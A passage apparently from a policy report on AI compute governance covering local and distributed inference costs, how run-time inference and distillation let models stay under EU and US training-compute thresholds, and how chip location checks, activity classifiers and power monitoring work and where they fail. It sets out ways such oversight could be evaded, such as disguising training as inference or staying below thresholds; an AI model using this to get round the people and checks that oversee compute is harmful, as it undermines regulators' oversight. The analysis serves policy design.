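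Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That would be around the end of 2027 at the earliest, at least 21 months after the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, so the forecast is more cautious than Epoch AI's range, even though Osman is an enthusiast for local AI.

### Spreading inference over many sites

An operator can spread inference across many sites by running a complete copy of the model at each one, or by dividing a single copy between them. Complete copies do not need to exchange data while they generate text, so the distance between them barely affects speed. A divided copy is much slower because the computation for each token has to pass through every site.

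Suppose four sites each hold a quarter of the layers in the trillion-weight example, and a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel from one site to the next. Each token requires four messages, including one back to the first site, for a total of 80 milliseconds. Reading the weights adds about 13 milliseconds, so one user would get about 11 tokens per second, compared with 75 if a single machine held the whole model. With ten sites, the speed would fall to about 5 tokens per second.

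Splitting the work inside each layer would be far slower. With 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, the delays alone would add 2.4 seconds per token. At the 4 microseconds that Hadidi estimated for a data-centre network, the same 120 exchanges would take about half a millisecond. Operators therefore split individual layers between chips in the same rack but not between cities.

Data volume is less of a problem during decode. If each site passes on about 7,000 numbers per token, as it would with a model as wide as K3, one crossing carries roughly 14 kilobytes. But a 100,000-token prompt produces about 1.4 gigabytes per crossing, which takes nearly two minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection.

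Network delay limits the speed for each user more than it limits total output, because a site can work on one user's token while another's is in transit. A model divided across sites could therefore be tolerable for jobs that can wait overnight, though it would stop whenever a site dropped out and no replacement was ready. As desktops gain memory, there is less reason to divide a model at all.

In *Beyond Training*, a companion to the hardware survey discussed earlier, Ansari (2026) argues that these arrangements weaken any oversight that looks for large, concentrated workloads. Running the largest models used to require tightly connected GPU clusters, which are fairly easy to detect. Ansari expects sparse mixture-of-experts models to make this work look like routine computing. Networks such as Petals and Bittensor already split requests between machines with different owners. Many small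 deployments could together use as much computing power as one large installation, with each too small to attract attention.

Ansari also worries that a rule covering inference within one country would lose much of its force if each country hosted only a fragment of the work. Such a network at least has an identity that someone could monitor, whereas nobody supervises a private machine running a downloaded model. For private machines, Ansari falls back on hardware controls.

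The argument about total use is logically sound, but Ansari offers it as a possibility and does not estimate how much inference already happens this way. The point about sparse models holds mainly for small numbers of users, because a busy service reads nearly all the experts at every step and still benefits from a tightly connected cluster. Together AI, another of Ansari's examples, is poor evidence of scattered inference because it mainly hosts models in data centres.

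### Why bulk inference stays in data centres

Cost is the strongest reason to doubt that inference will scatter. A $22,299 Mac Studio running the trillion-weight example at maximum speed, day and night for three years, would generate about 7.1 billion tokens. The purchase price alone would come to $3.14 per million tokens, or about $75 per million if the owner used it for an hour a day.

A server with eight H200s has a combined memory bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes per second. If it served 256 users together, it would read all 500 gigabytes of weights at each step and could take about 77 steps per second, for a maximum of roughly 19,700 tokens per second. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a million tokens would cost about $0.34. Reading the users' KV caches would raise that cost, perhaps by half, but the server would still be several times cheaper per token than the Mac under ideal conditions.

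Larger installations are even more efficient. Dell lists one of its servers with Nvidia B300 GPUs as suitable for K3, but the GPU rental company Hyperstack says Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked accelerators. With the experts spread over that many chips, each chip holds only a few and can apply them to tokens from very many users.

A thousand 512-gigabyte Mac Studios would cost $22.3 million and generate at most 75,000 tokens per second with the trillion-weight model. Four of the H200 servers could produce slightly more. Neither a company that sells inference nor a criminal group with a limited budget would have much reason to choose the desktops.

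But the cost argument applies only to new machines, and many people already own suitable ones. If the M5 Ultra draws 480 watts, generating a million tokens at full speed takes about 1.8 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $0.27 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is no more than the data-centre figure. Some users will also pay extra for privacy, or because no cloud provider will serve them.

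Concentrating a workload does not always make it conspicuous. Thirty-two GPUs that outperform a thousand desktops would fit in one or two racks, in a room few people would notice. Concentration still helps oversight because most buyers of bulk inference will rent from a company that knows who they are.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If hosted tokens became expensive or rationed, more firms might buy their own machines to run models locally. But they would have to compete for the same scarce memory, so a large shift to desktops in the next year or two seems unlikely.

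### One copy or thousands

Some dangers require only one running copy of a model, such as a person seeking technical help with a weapon or an intruder looking for a flaw in one organisation's software. These users need good answers, but not many. Even at half its maximum speed, a single M5 Ultra running the trillion-weight model would generate about 97 million tokens a month, far more than one person could read. Controls on large purchases of chips would not prevent this use, and inspectors looking for busy data centres would not detect it.

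Other dangers come from scale. An operation that held 10,000 fraudulent conversations at once, at 10 tokens per second each, would need 100,000 tokens per second, more than the thousand Mac Studios could supply. The same applies to flooding a country's public debate with personalised messages or replacing the staff of a large research laboratory with AI agents. An operator on this scale has to buy or rent a lot of hardware, which leaves a trail of invoices, customer accounts and electricity bills. Smaller models might be good enough for fraud and would reduce the hardware needed, but they would not eliminate the need for capacity.

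Many cases fall between these extremes, because running a model for longer can substitute for running more copies of it. One machine running for 100 days can do as much work as 100 machines running for a day, if the task can wait. Someone with time to search for a weakness may need only one machine, while an attacker who has to act before defenders respond may need hundreds.

For dangers that require only one running copy of a model, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters more than the number of privately owned chips. If a closed model acquired a dangerous ability and the recent averages held, an open-weight model would match it about four months later, and a version that runs on a gaming card might follow within a year or so. Those intervals depend on developers continuing to publish their best weights. Once the weights are published, limits on later chip sales can slow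 the growth of large services, but they cannot stop people from running the model on machines they already have.

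## What cheaper inference does to training-compute thresholds

Training-compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, so cheaper chips don't change any model's count, but they let more developers afford enough training to cross the threshold. Cheaper inference also matters below the threshold, because users can get better answers from a smaller model by running it for longer, and those operations aren't added to the model's total under any law.

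### The cost of crossing a threshold

Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a figure also given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). At 40 per cent of that peak, one H100 would need about 7 million hours to do 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would need about a month. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that much computation would cost about $14 million. The table shows the cost of reaching three totals that have legal consequences, at this price and at half of it.

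| Training compute | Legal consequence | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU: probably a general-purpose model, with basic duties | 70,000 | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of high-impact capabilities | 7 million | $14 million | $7 million |
| 10^26 | California and New York: frontier model | 70 million | $140 million | $70 million |

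These figures cover only the final training run. Staff, data, experiments and failed runs cost extra, which may be why the Commission's estimate for 10^25 FLOP is tens of millions of euros.

At the rates of hardware improvement discussed earlier, the price would halve in about two to three years. A developer could save as much immediately by training at 8 bits, because an H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so the total would stay at 10^25 while machine time fell by up to half.

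Cheaper hardware makes the most difference in the first row. Only well-funded companies can still afford a $70 million run, but many small firms and university groups could pay $70,000. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 after a public consultation because several of its examples below that level were research models from academic groups and non-profits. As prices fall, more such groups will be able to exceed the new threshold too, although the Act exempts research models that are never put on the market.

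Cheaper hardware would have had the opposite effect under the cost test that New York dropped. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar $100 million test, as Pistillo and colleagues note. On the assumptions above, that test would have covered a model just over 10^26 operations at $2 an hour, but not at prices below about $1.42.

The new inference chips have little effect on the cost of pre-training, the long first stage of training, because pre-training depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed.

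### Capability bought at run time

The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is enough for a model with 100 billion active weights to generate about 50 trillion tokens, at two operations per weight per token. A user can get much better answers with a tiny fraction of that. For example, the model could make a thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and the user could keep the best one. The attempts would take 10 million tokens and 2 × 10^18 operations, a five-millionth of the threshold. These operations don't count toward the threshold because they happen after training.

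The method is also affordable. For the trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model described earlier, generating 10 million tokens would cost about $3.40 on a shared H200 server. An M5 Ultra desktop making one attempt at a time could generate them in about 37 hours at its maximum speed.

Fast-memory chips help more with the other main method, a single long chain of reasoning, because its steps must be generated one after another. An H200 running the 70-billion-weight model can generate at most 69 tokens per second for one user, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take at least 24 minutes. They would take half a minute at the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Groq hardware, although that measurement used a smaller model.

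Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calls this inference at deployment and distinguishes it from inference that a developer uses as part of training. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that using 10 times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. For example, he suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

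That example depends on the exchange rate. Ten thousand is four tenfold increases, and at the low end of Epoch AI's range each is worth a factor of 3. Together they would be worth a factor of 3^4, or 81, so the model would match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. At the high end, it would match one trained with 10^28 operations. Ord's figure is between the two, but he assumes that the gains continue through all four increases and acknowledges that they often level off after a few.

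Developers have been finding ways to delay that point. Ord reports that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The models differ, so extra inference cannot explain the whole gap in their scores. Ord also thinks that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations.

Extra inference works best when someone can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. It also reduces the number of tasks an operator can handle. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can complete only 1 per cent as many tasks. Chips that made each token ten times cheaper would raise that figure to 10 per cent for the same money.

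Heavy inference is therefore most useful to someone with a few important tasks. Ord applies this to stolen models. The weights would be less valuable to a thief who wanted to run a large service, because most of the cost would be in running the model. But a thief who wanted only a few dangerous answers, such as help with a biological weapon, would have more models to choose from, since weaker ones could reach the necessary level with enough inference.

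### Inference inside training

A developer can also run a model at length to produce better outputs and then train a model on them. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated, with 25,000 games in each round.

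After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network scored 3,055. Training alone had brought the network to a professional level, but search at inference time added more than 2,000 points.

It is uncertain whether the full cycle would work for language models. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no laboratory was known to have used it successfully for them, though OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 partly on text generated by o1. The version in which a developer only generates synthetic data and keeps the best of it is easier to apply.

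Inference chips could make this kind of training cheaper. Batching thousands of attempts reduces the need for fast memory, but the chips still have to read a large KV cache for each long attempt. A developer might therefore generate attempts on chips with high memory bandwidth and update the weights on GPUs. Operations on both kinds of chip would count towards the threshold.

Ord worries that companies could use these methods to make their internal models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. He reads the EU threshold as leading to oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo finds that the Act does apply to AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari adds that the duties for such use remain undeveloped.

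### What the EU counts

The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. An annex gives more specific instructions.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
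| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs (a reward model) | No |
| Evaluations, safety testing and exploratory research | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

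The last rule keeps the count independent of how much memory a chip has. Training produces many intermediate results, and a chip short of memory may discard them and calculate them again later. If it repeats the whole first pass through the model, the work rises from about six operations per weight per token to eight. A chip with more memory can avoid this repetition, but the legal total is the same for both chips.

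The guidelines also make the Act's reference to floating-point operations less important. Providers may estimate the total for a large dense model with the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That rule ignores the number format, so it gives the same total whether the model was trained with integers or floating-point numbers.

The annex does not name reinforcement learning. The compute used to update the model's weights clearly counts, because the Commission includes all compute that contributes directly to such updates. The compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning should probably count too, since those attempts contribute to its capabilities in much the same way as private synthetic data.

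This interpretation can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The 100-billion-weight example from the start of the report took 9 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. Suppose its developer then applies reinforcement learning to 1.5 trillion tokens that the model generates itself. Generating each token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, which adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. Without the generation, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so a provider this close to the threshold could honestly arrive at a figure on either side of it.

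Leaving out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and has it generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data. If the parent uses 200 billion weights per token, generating the data takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The company then trains a dense model with 50 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, including the new data, which takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model's total is 5.3 × 10^24, about half the 10^25 threshold, although it learned partly from a model trained with five times the threshold.

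The Commission might still treat a compressed version of a covered model as the same model, because it regards later development by the same provider as part of one lifecycle. But that lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, so a small model with its own pre-training looks more like a new model. Distilled models are also cheaper to run, so they are well suited to desktops and heavy inference.

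Ansari describes four methods, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use an unusually large amount of inference. The Commission's rule on reused weights largely prevents a company that does all the training from using the first three to stay below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Any company can still use large amounts of inference to stay below the threshold.

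### How well training compute predicts capability

The case for a compute threshold rests on the assumption that models trained with more compute are usually more capable. Sara Hooker challenged this assumption in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what people do with a model after training.

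In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) criticizes regulators for relying on pre-training to remain the main source of progress. He argues that good training text is running short, citing an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models already use about 15 trillion. If companies turn to reasoning instead, more of them could produce frontier systems, and regulators could no longer watch just a few large developers. He also notes that Article 51 applies to "models", although some of the risk now comes from the agents and other systems that people build around them.

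Before the Commission published its guidelines, Caputo doubted that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would cover the real source of reasoning models' capabilities unless regulators interpreted it quite broadly. The Commission has since interpreted it to cover much of the inference done during training, but not inference at deployment. Caputo's concern that pre-training was reaching a limit looks less convincing now. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, compared with 32.6 billion for K2, so training on each token takes about three times as much compute.

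Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the link between training compute and capability is weaker but still exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They attribute this to reasoning at run time, synthetic data and training methods that rely heavily on inference. They still consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release. Their data were limited, and they relied partly on informal discussions with company employees. They also wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

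Training compute can overstate or understate an individual model's ability. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 operations to post-train Grok 4, without a significant improvement in performance. He suggests that reinforcement learning may be a very inefficient use of compute, in which case a high total can overstate a model's ability.

K2-Horizon, which its developers rank near the top of the open-weight models, may be an example of the opposite. With only 23 billion weights active per token, it would need about 72 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Two of the small models in the Commission's annex used 36 trillion tokens, and with that amount K2-Horizon would reach about 5 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data could add many more operations, so this does not prove that the model is below the threshold, but it shows how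 a sparse model can come close to the open-weight frontier with a modest operation count.

A growing number of ordinary models are also crossing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But a weak predictor can still help choose which models to examine, and defenders of thresholds ask for little more than that.

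### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its main title with the later Joint Research Centre study, argues that regulators should use compute to find potentially risky models and then evaluate them. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should help determine which safeguards the model needs. Pistillo and colleagues agree and add that there must be a way to update the threshold. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers and the Joint Research Centre study, so these defences are not fully independent.

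Erben and colleagues list four advantages of training compute: it tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can potentially verify it, and it tracks cost, so it directs regulation at companies with the most resources. Cheaper hardware weakens the link to cost, and heavier use of inference weakens the link to capability. Neither change affects developers' ability to estimate training compute in advance, which is its main advantage over testing a finished model.

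The argument that a compute threshold is a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures risk imprecisely. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its provider does some unnecessary work, and the evaluation can correct the mistake. The argument deals less well with run-time scaling, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never receive the evaluation that would reveal the problem. The Commission can designate such a model on other evidence, but only if it notices the model first.

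*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes basing rules on how autonomously an agent operates and extends the discussion of compute to inference. It still concludes that, for existential risks, nobody currently has a better method of evaluation than training compute.

### Proposals to revise the threshold

As training gets cheaper and more developers can afford 10^25 operations, a regulator who wants to focus on the most advanced models has to raise the threshold. But as inference gets cheaper, a regulator who worries about smaller models with large inference budgets has to lower it.

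Erben and colleagues favour the first aim and recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. A threshold that follows the frontier would adjust to cheaper hardware automatically, and it fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But last year's frontier models would drop out of the group without becoming any less capable.

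The Commission can change the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi. The EU's AI Omnibus amended the Act in July but kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The consolidated Act still sets the threshold at 10^25.

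A provider whose model is above the threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so this argument should get easier for a model just above 10^25 as the most advanced models improve. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It also can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission looks at the risk before mitigation. With tens of models above the threshold, reviewing them one at a time would be slower than updating the threshold.

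Ord suggests a two-part threshold as one option. It would cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to use large amounts of inference. He recognises that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. The lower figure would also cover many more developers, because 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million on the earlier assumptions and training models to reason at length is now common.

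Regulators could instead rely more on tests of what a model can do. Ord says this would be possible under the EU Act but not under California's SB 53. The Joint Research Centre has published a proposal for a dual trigger that would combine capability tests with benchmarks for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. According to the proposal, safety benchmarks are still in development. Testing also comes late because it requires a model that is at least partly trained.

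Any such test has to specify an inference budget, because a model that fails in one attempt may succeed when given a thousand. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. A budget set in tokens would become outdated as better hardware made tokens cheaper. At $0.34 per million tokens, $1,000 buys about 3 billion tokens, and at half that price it would buy about 6 billion. Regulators could set the budget in money and recalculate the number of tokens every year, so that the test reflected what a determined user could afford.

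Another Joint Research Centre study proposes counting a model's users, or its "reach", as a further sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This measure would cover a popular model whatever its training compute, including one that became popular because new chips made it cheap to run. It would not help with a person who runs a downloaded model privately and needs only a few good answers. Testing open-weight models with a large amount of inference compute before release is more useful for that case.

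## What chip and data-centre monitoring can still see

Regulators mostly rely on developers' own compute figures, and export officials often lose track of a chip once the buyer has it. To check the figures or trace the chips, they need evidence from the hardware or the building that houses it. This could be a chip's location, its behaviour while running, the site's electricity use, or a record of the calculations. New memory designs hardly affect location checks, but they make estimates based on chip activity or electricity use less reliable, because those estimates depend on knowing how an ordinary GPU behaves.

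### Location from signal delay

In delay-based location verification, a "landmark" server at a known site sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond

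If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres if the signal went through fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious official would allow 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose an exporter has shipped chips to Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres, so it cannot be in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A 30-millisecond reply would be much less informative, because the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away or nearby on a congested network. Landmarks in several cities narrow the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them.

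The method is harder to use near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds, and network equipment uses up part of that time. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an IEEE Spectrum report, cites an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The analysis found that even under the best conditions, such a system could hardly narrow a chip's location to less than about 20 kilometres. That is often precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same area.

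Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because GPS signals are too easy to fake and often don't reach the inside of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, found delay-based schemes the most promising. Ansari reports their estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

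Timing shows where the reply came from, but officials also have to know which chip sent it. A chip can identify itself with a secret key, but someone with physical access to the chip might extract that key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its own hardware characteristics instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, but the result may not hold for hundreds of thousands of ageing chips.

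The type of memory doesn't affect any of this. An LPU or an analog chip could sign a random number as well as a GPU, if its designer included a protected key. But SRAM designs mean more devices to track, because each chip holds so little of a model. Local machines are a bigger problem. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, and a desktop computer can run a downloaded model without a network connection.

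### What the Chip Security Act would cover

The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a condition of exporting advanced chips from the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Congress still had to pass that bill, so the Act was not yet law in early December.

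*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the defence bill in June, is the most detailed recent text. Eastland's sources said the measure had changed very little since then, but the final wording may differ in details. The June text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products sent abroad. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the original House bill gave it 180 days.

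Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. It could be an audit at the buyer's site, regular statements from a trusted operator that all its chips are accounted for, or delay checks through a landmark server. The Act would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks.

The June text covers items under the export classifications, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It excludes anything that companies do not design or market for data centres, along with ordinary central processors and network switches. This gives the following results for the hardware discussed so far.

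| Hardware | Covered when exported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | Yes | Data-centre chip with a TPP of 9,840 |
| d-Matrix Corsair and Raptor | If they meet a 3A090 test | Data-centre products; in-memory processors are within the entry |
| Taalas HC1 | Unclear | Its TPP depends on an undisclosed input precision |
| Hypothetical stacked-DRAM package with a TPP of 1,592 | Only as a "similar" item | Below every 3A090 test |
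| Gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more | No | Needs a licence for China but is not a data-centre product |
| Mac Studio | No | Not a data-centre product |

The Act would therefore miss the same chips that the export rules miss, those with fast memory but little arithmetic capacity. Commerce could use the phrase about similar items to cover them, if officials notice such chips. Leaving out workstations is reasonable for a law against large-scale smuggling, and it spares gamers and small firms. But workstations are also the machines best suited to running one private copy of a large model.

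The Act also would not cover most chips already abroad, unless someone re-exported them or transferred them within a country after the requirement took effect.

### Whether tracking would catch smugglers

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Supporters of tracking argue that officials could have noticed many of those chips going missing.

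Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. He is right, and more precise timing would not help. Identifying a chip's user requires customer checks, which cloud companies are better placed to make.

Hoefer also warns that senders can route location signals through proxy networks. This works against systems that trust an internet address, but it is less effective against systems that time a signed reply, because the detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away.

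His complaint about cost is harder to dismiss, because honest companies would pay for tracking that smugglers would avoid. Tracking can still expose a smuggler if officials keep a list of exported chips and treat a long gap in a chip's reporting as a reason to inspect. The June text allows for such a list and for reports of failed checks after owners have had time to repair a fault. Officials would have to distinguish stolen chips from the broken and stored ones that a large fleet always contains.

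Critics also fear that tracking would let someone switch chips off remotely. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the June text, which bars anyone from reading the Act as directing Commerce to require kill switches but does not stop a company from building one.

The industry's claim that tracking is infeasible has become difficult to defend. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies had called it untested and possibly unworkable. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster it could meet the Act's requirements. Then, on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software.

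Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips, and the owners of the covered GPUs agreed to take part. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that, as recently as early November, the software was voluntary for most customers and did not automatically give Nvidia everyone's location data. Nvidia has shown that it can track chips for willing customers, but not how often the software would catch customers who are unwilling.

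### Telling training from inference

A chip's activity gives some idea of whether it is training a model or generating text for customers. During a large training run, thousands of chips do arithmetic at a high, steady rate for weeks. They also exchange corrections to the weights at regular intervals, so their network traffic rises and falls together. A chip generating text spends more of its time reading memory, and its load varies with customer demand over the day. In the earlier example, an H200 serving 27 users read its memory at full speed but used only about 7 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

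Software can learn these patterns. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Researchers trained them on data from MIT's Supercloud computing system, including power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory bandwidth. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Fleet Intelligence already records similar measurements, though its purpose is to help operators run their data centres.

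A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy can help choose which jobs to examine, but its results alone are not enough to accuse anyone. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of training runs and 95 per cent of other jobs. It would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Real performance could be worse, because nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work, and the classifiers become less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers.

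New hardware changes what normal chip activity looks like. Single-user decode keeps about a quarter of an LPU's arithmetic units busy, compared with 0.5 per cent on an H200. A classifier that learned from GPUs to associate busy arithmetic units with training might therefore mistake decode on an LPU for training. An in-memory chip leaves its weights in place, so some measurements of memory traffic may have no equivalent on it.

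Hard-wired chips are easier to judge. An HC1 can generate text that someone later uses for training, but it cannot train a new model itself, so identifying the chip is enough to rule out training on it.

Training itself is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, by the earlier count, generating the model's attempts takes a quarter of the operations and learning from them takes the rest. But if the chips run at 7 per cent of their peak speed while generating and 40 per cent while learning, generation takes up about two-thirds of the time. An inspector who checked the cluster at random times would usually see what looks like inference.

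If the developer generated the attempts on separate chips with faster memory, those chips' activity would look much like that of a public chatbot service. An inspector would need other clues, such as regular deliveries of updated weights or the absence of outside customers. Ansari expects the two activities to become harder to tell apart, and notes that nobody has produced a comprehensive framework for governing compute used at inference time.

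### Electricity and heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a power meter and an infrared camera measure much the same thing. The meter is more precise, but it requires cooperation from the owner or the electricity supplier. Infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre from a distance.

Chip and data-centre monitoring both work well for large training runs. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, finishing in 100 days would take about 41 megawatts of continuous power. A run at the EU threshold would take about 4 megawatts. More efficient GPUs will reduce these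 figures, but the new inference chips will have little effect on them because they are not meant for pre-training.

Inference is different because the power needed to run a large model depends heavily on where its weights are stored. By the earlier estimates, LPUs holding a trillion weights could draw 750 kilowatts, while a Mac Studio holding them in compressed form could draw about half a kilowatt. High power use can show that a site is worth inspecting, but a site with low power use could still be running a capable model.

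Ansari rates power monitoring as ready only for coarse detection. No published study measures how often it would misclassify other work as AI training, and regulators would need that error rate before basing a decision on a power reading.

### Records of the work itself

Applying a training threshold requires knowing how much computation was used to train a particular model. Location, activity and power are all indirect evidence of this. A record made by the chip or the developer could connect the model to the amount of computation used.

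One way to make such a record is to put a meter on the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security blocks count down an allowance of work. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would equal at most half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it checks everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

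Inspectors could also check a developer's records by repeating part of the training. In a method called proof of learning, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and records which data it used between copies. An inspector loads a saved copy, repeats the training steps that followed and compares the result with the next copy. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version in which the chips themselves would log fingerprints of the weights, and the two sides would run the checks on a computer cluster they both trusted.

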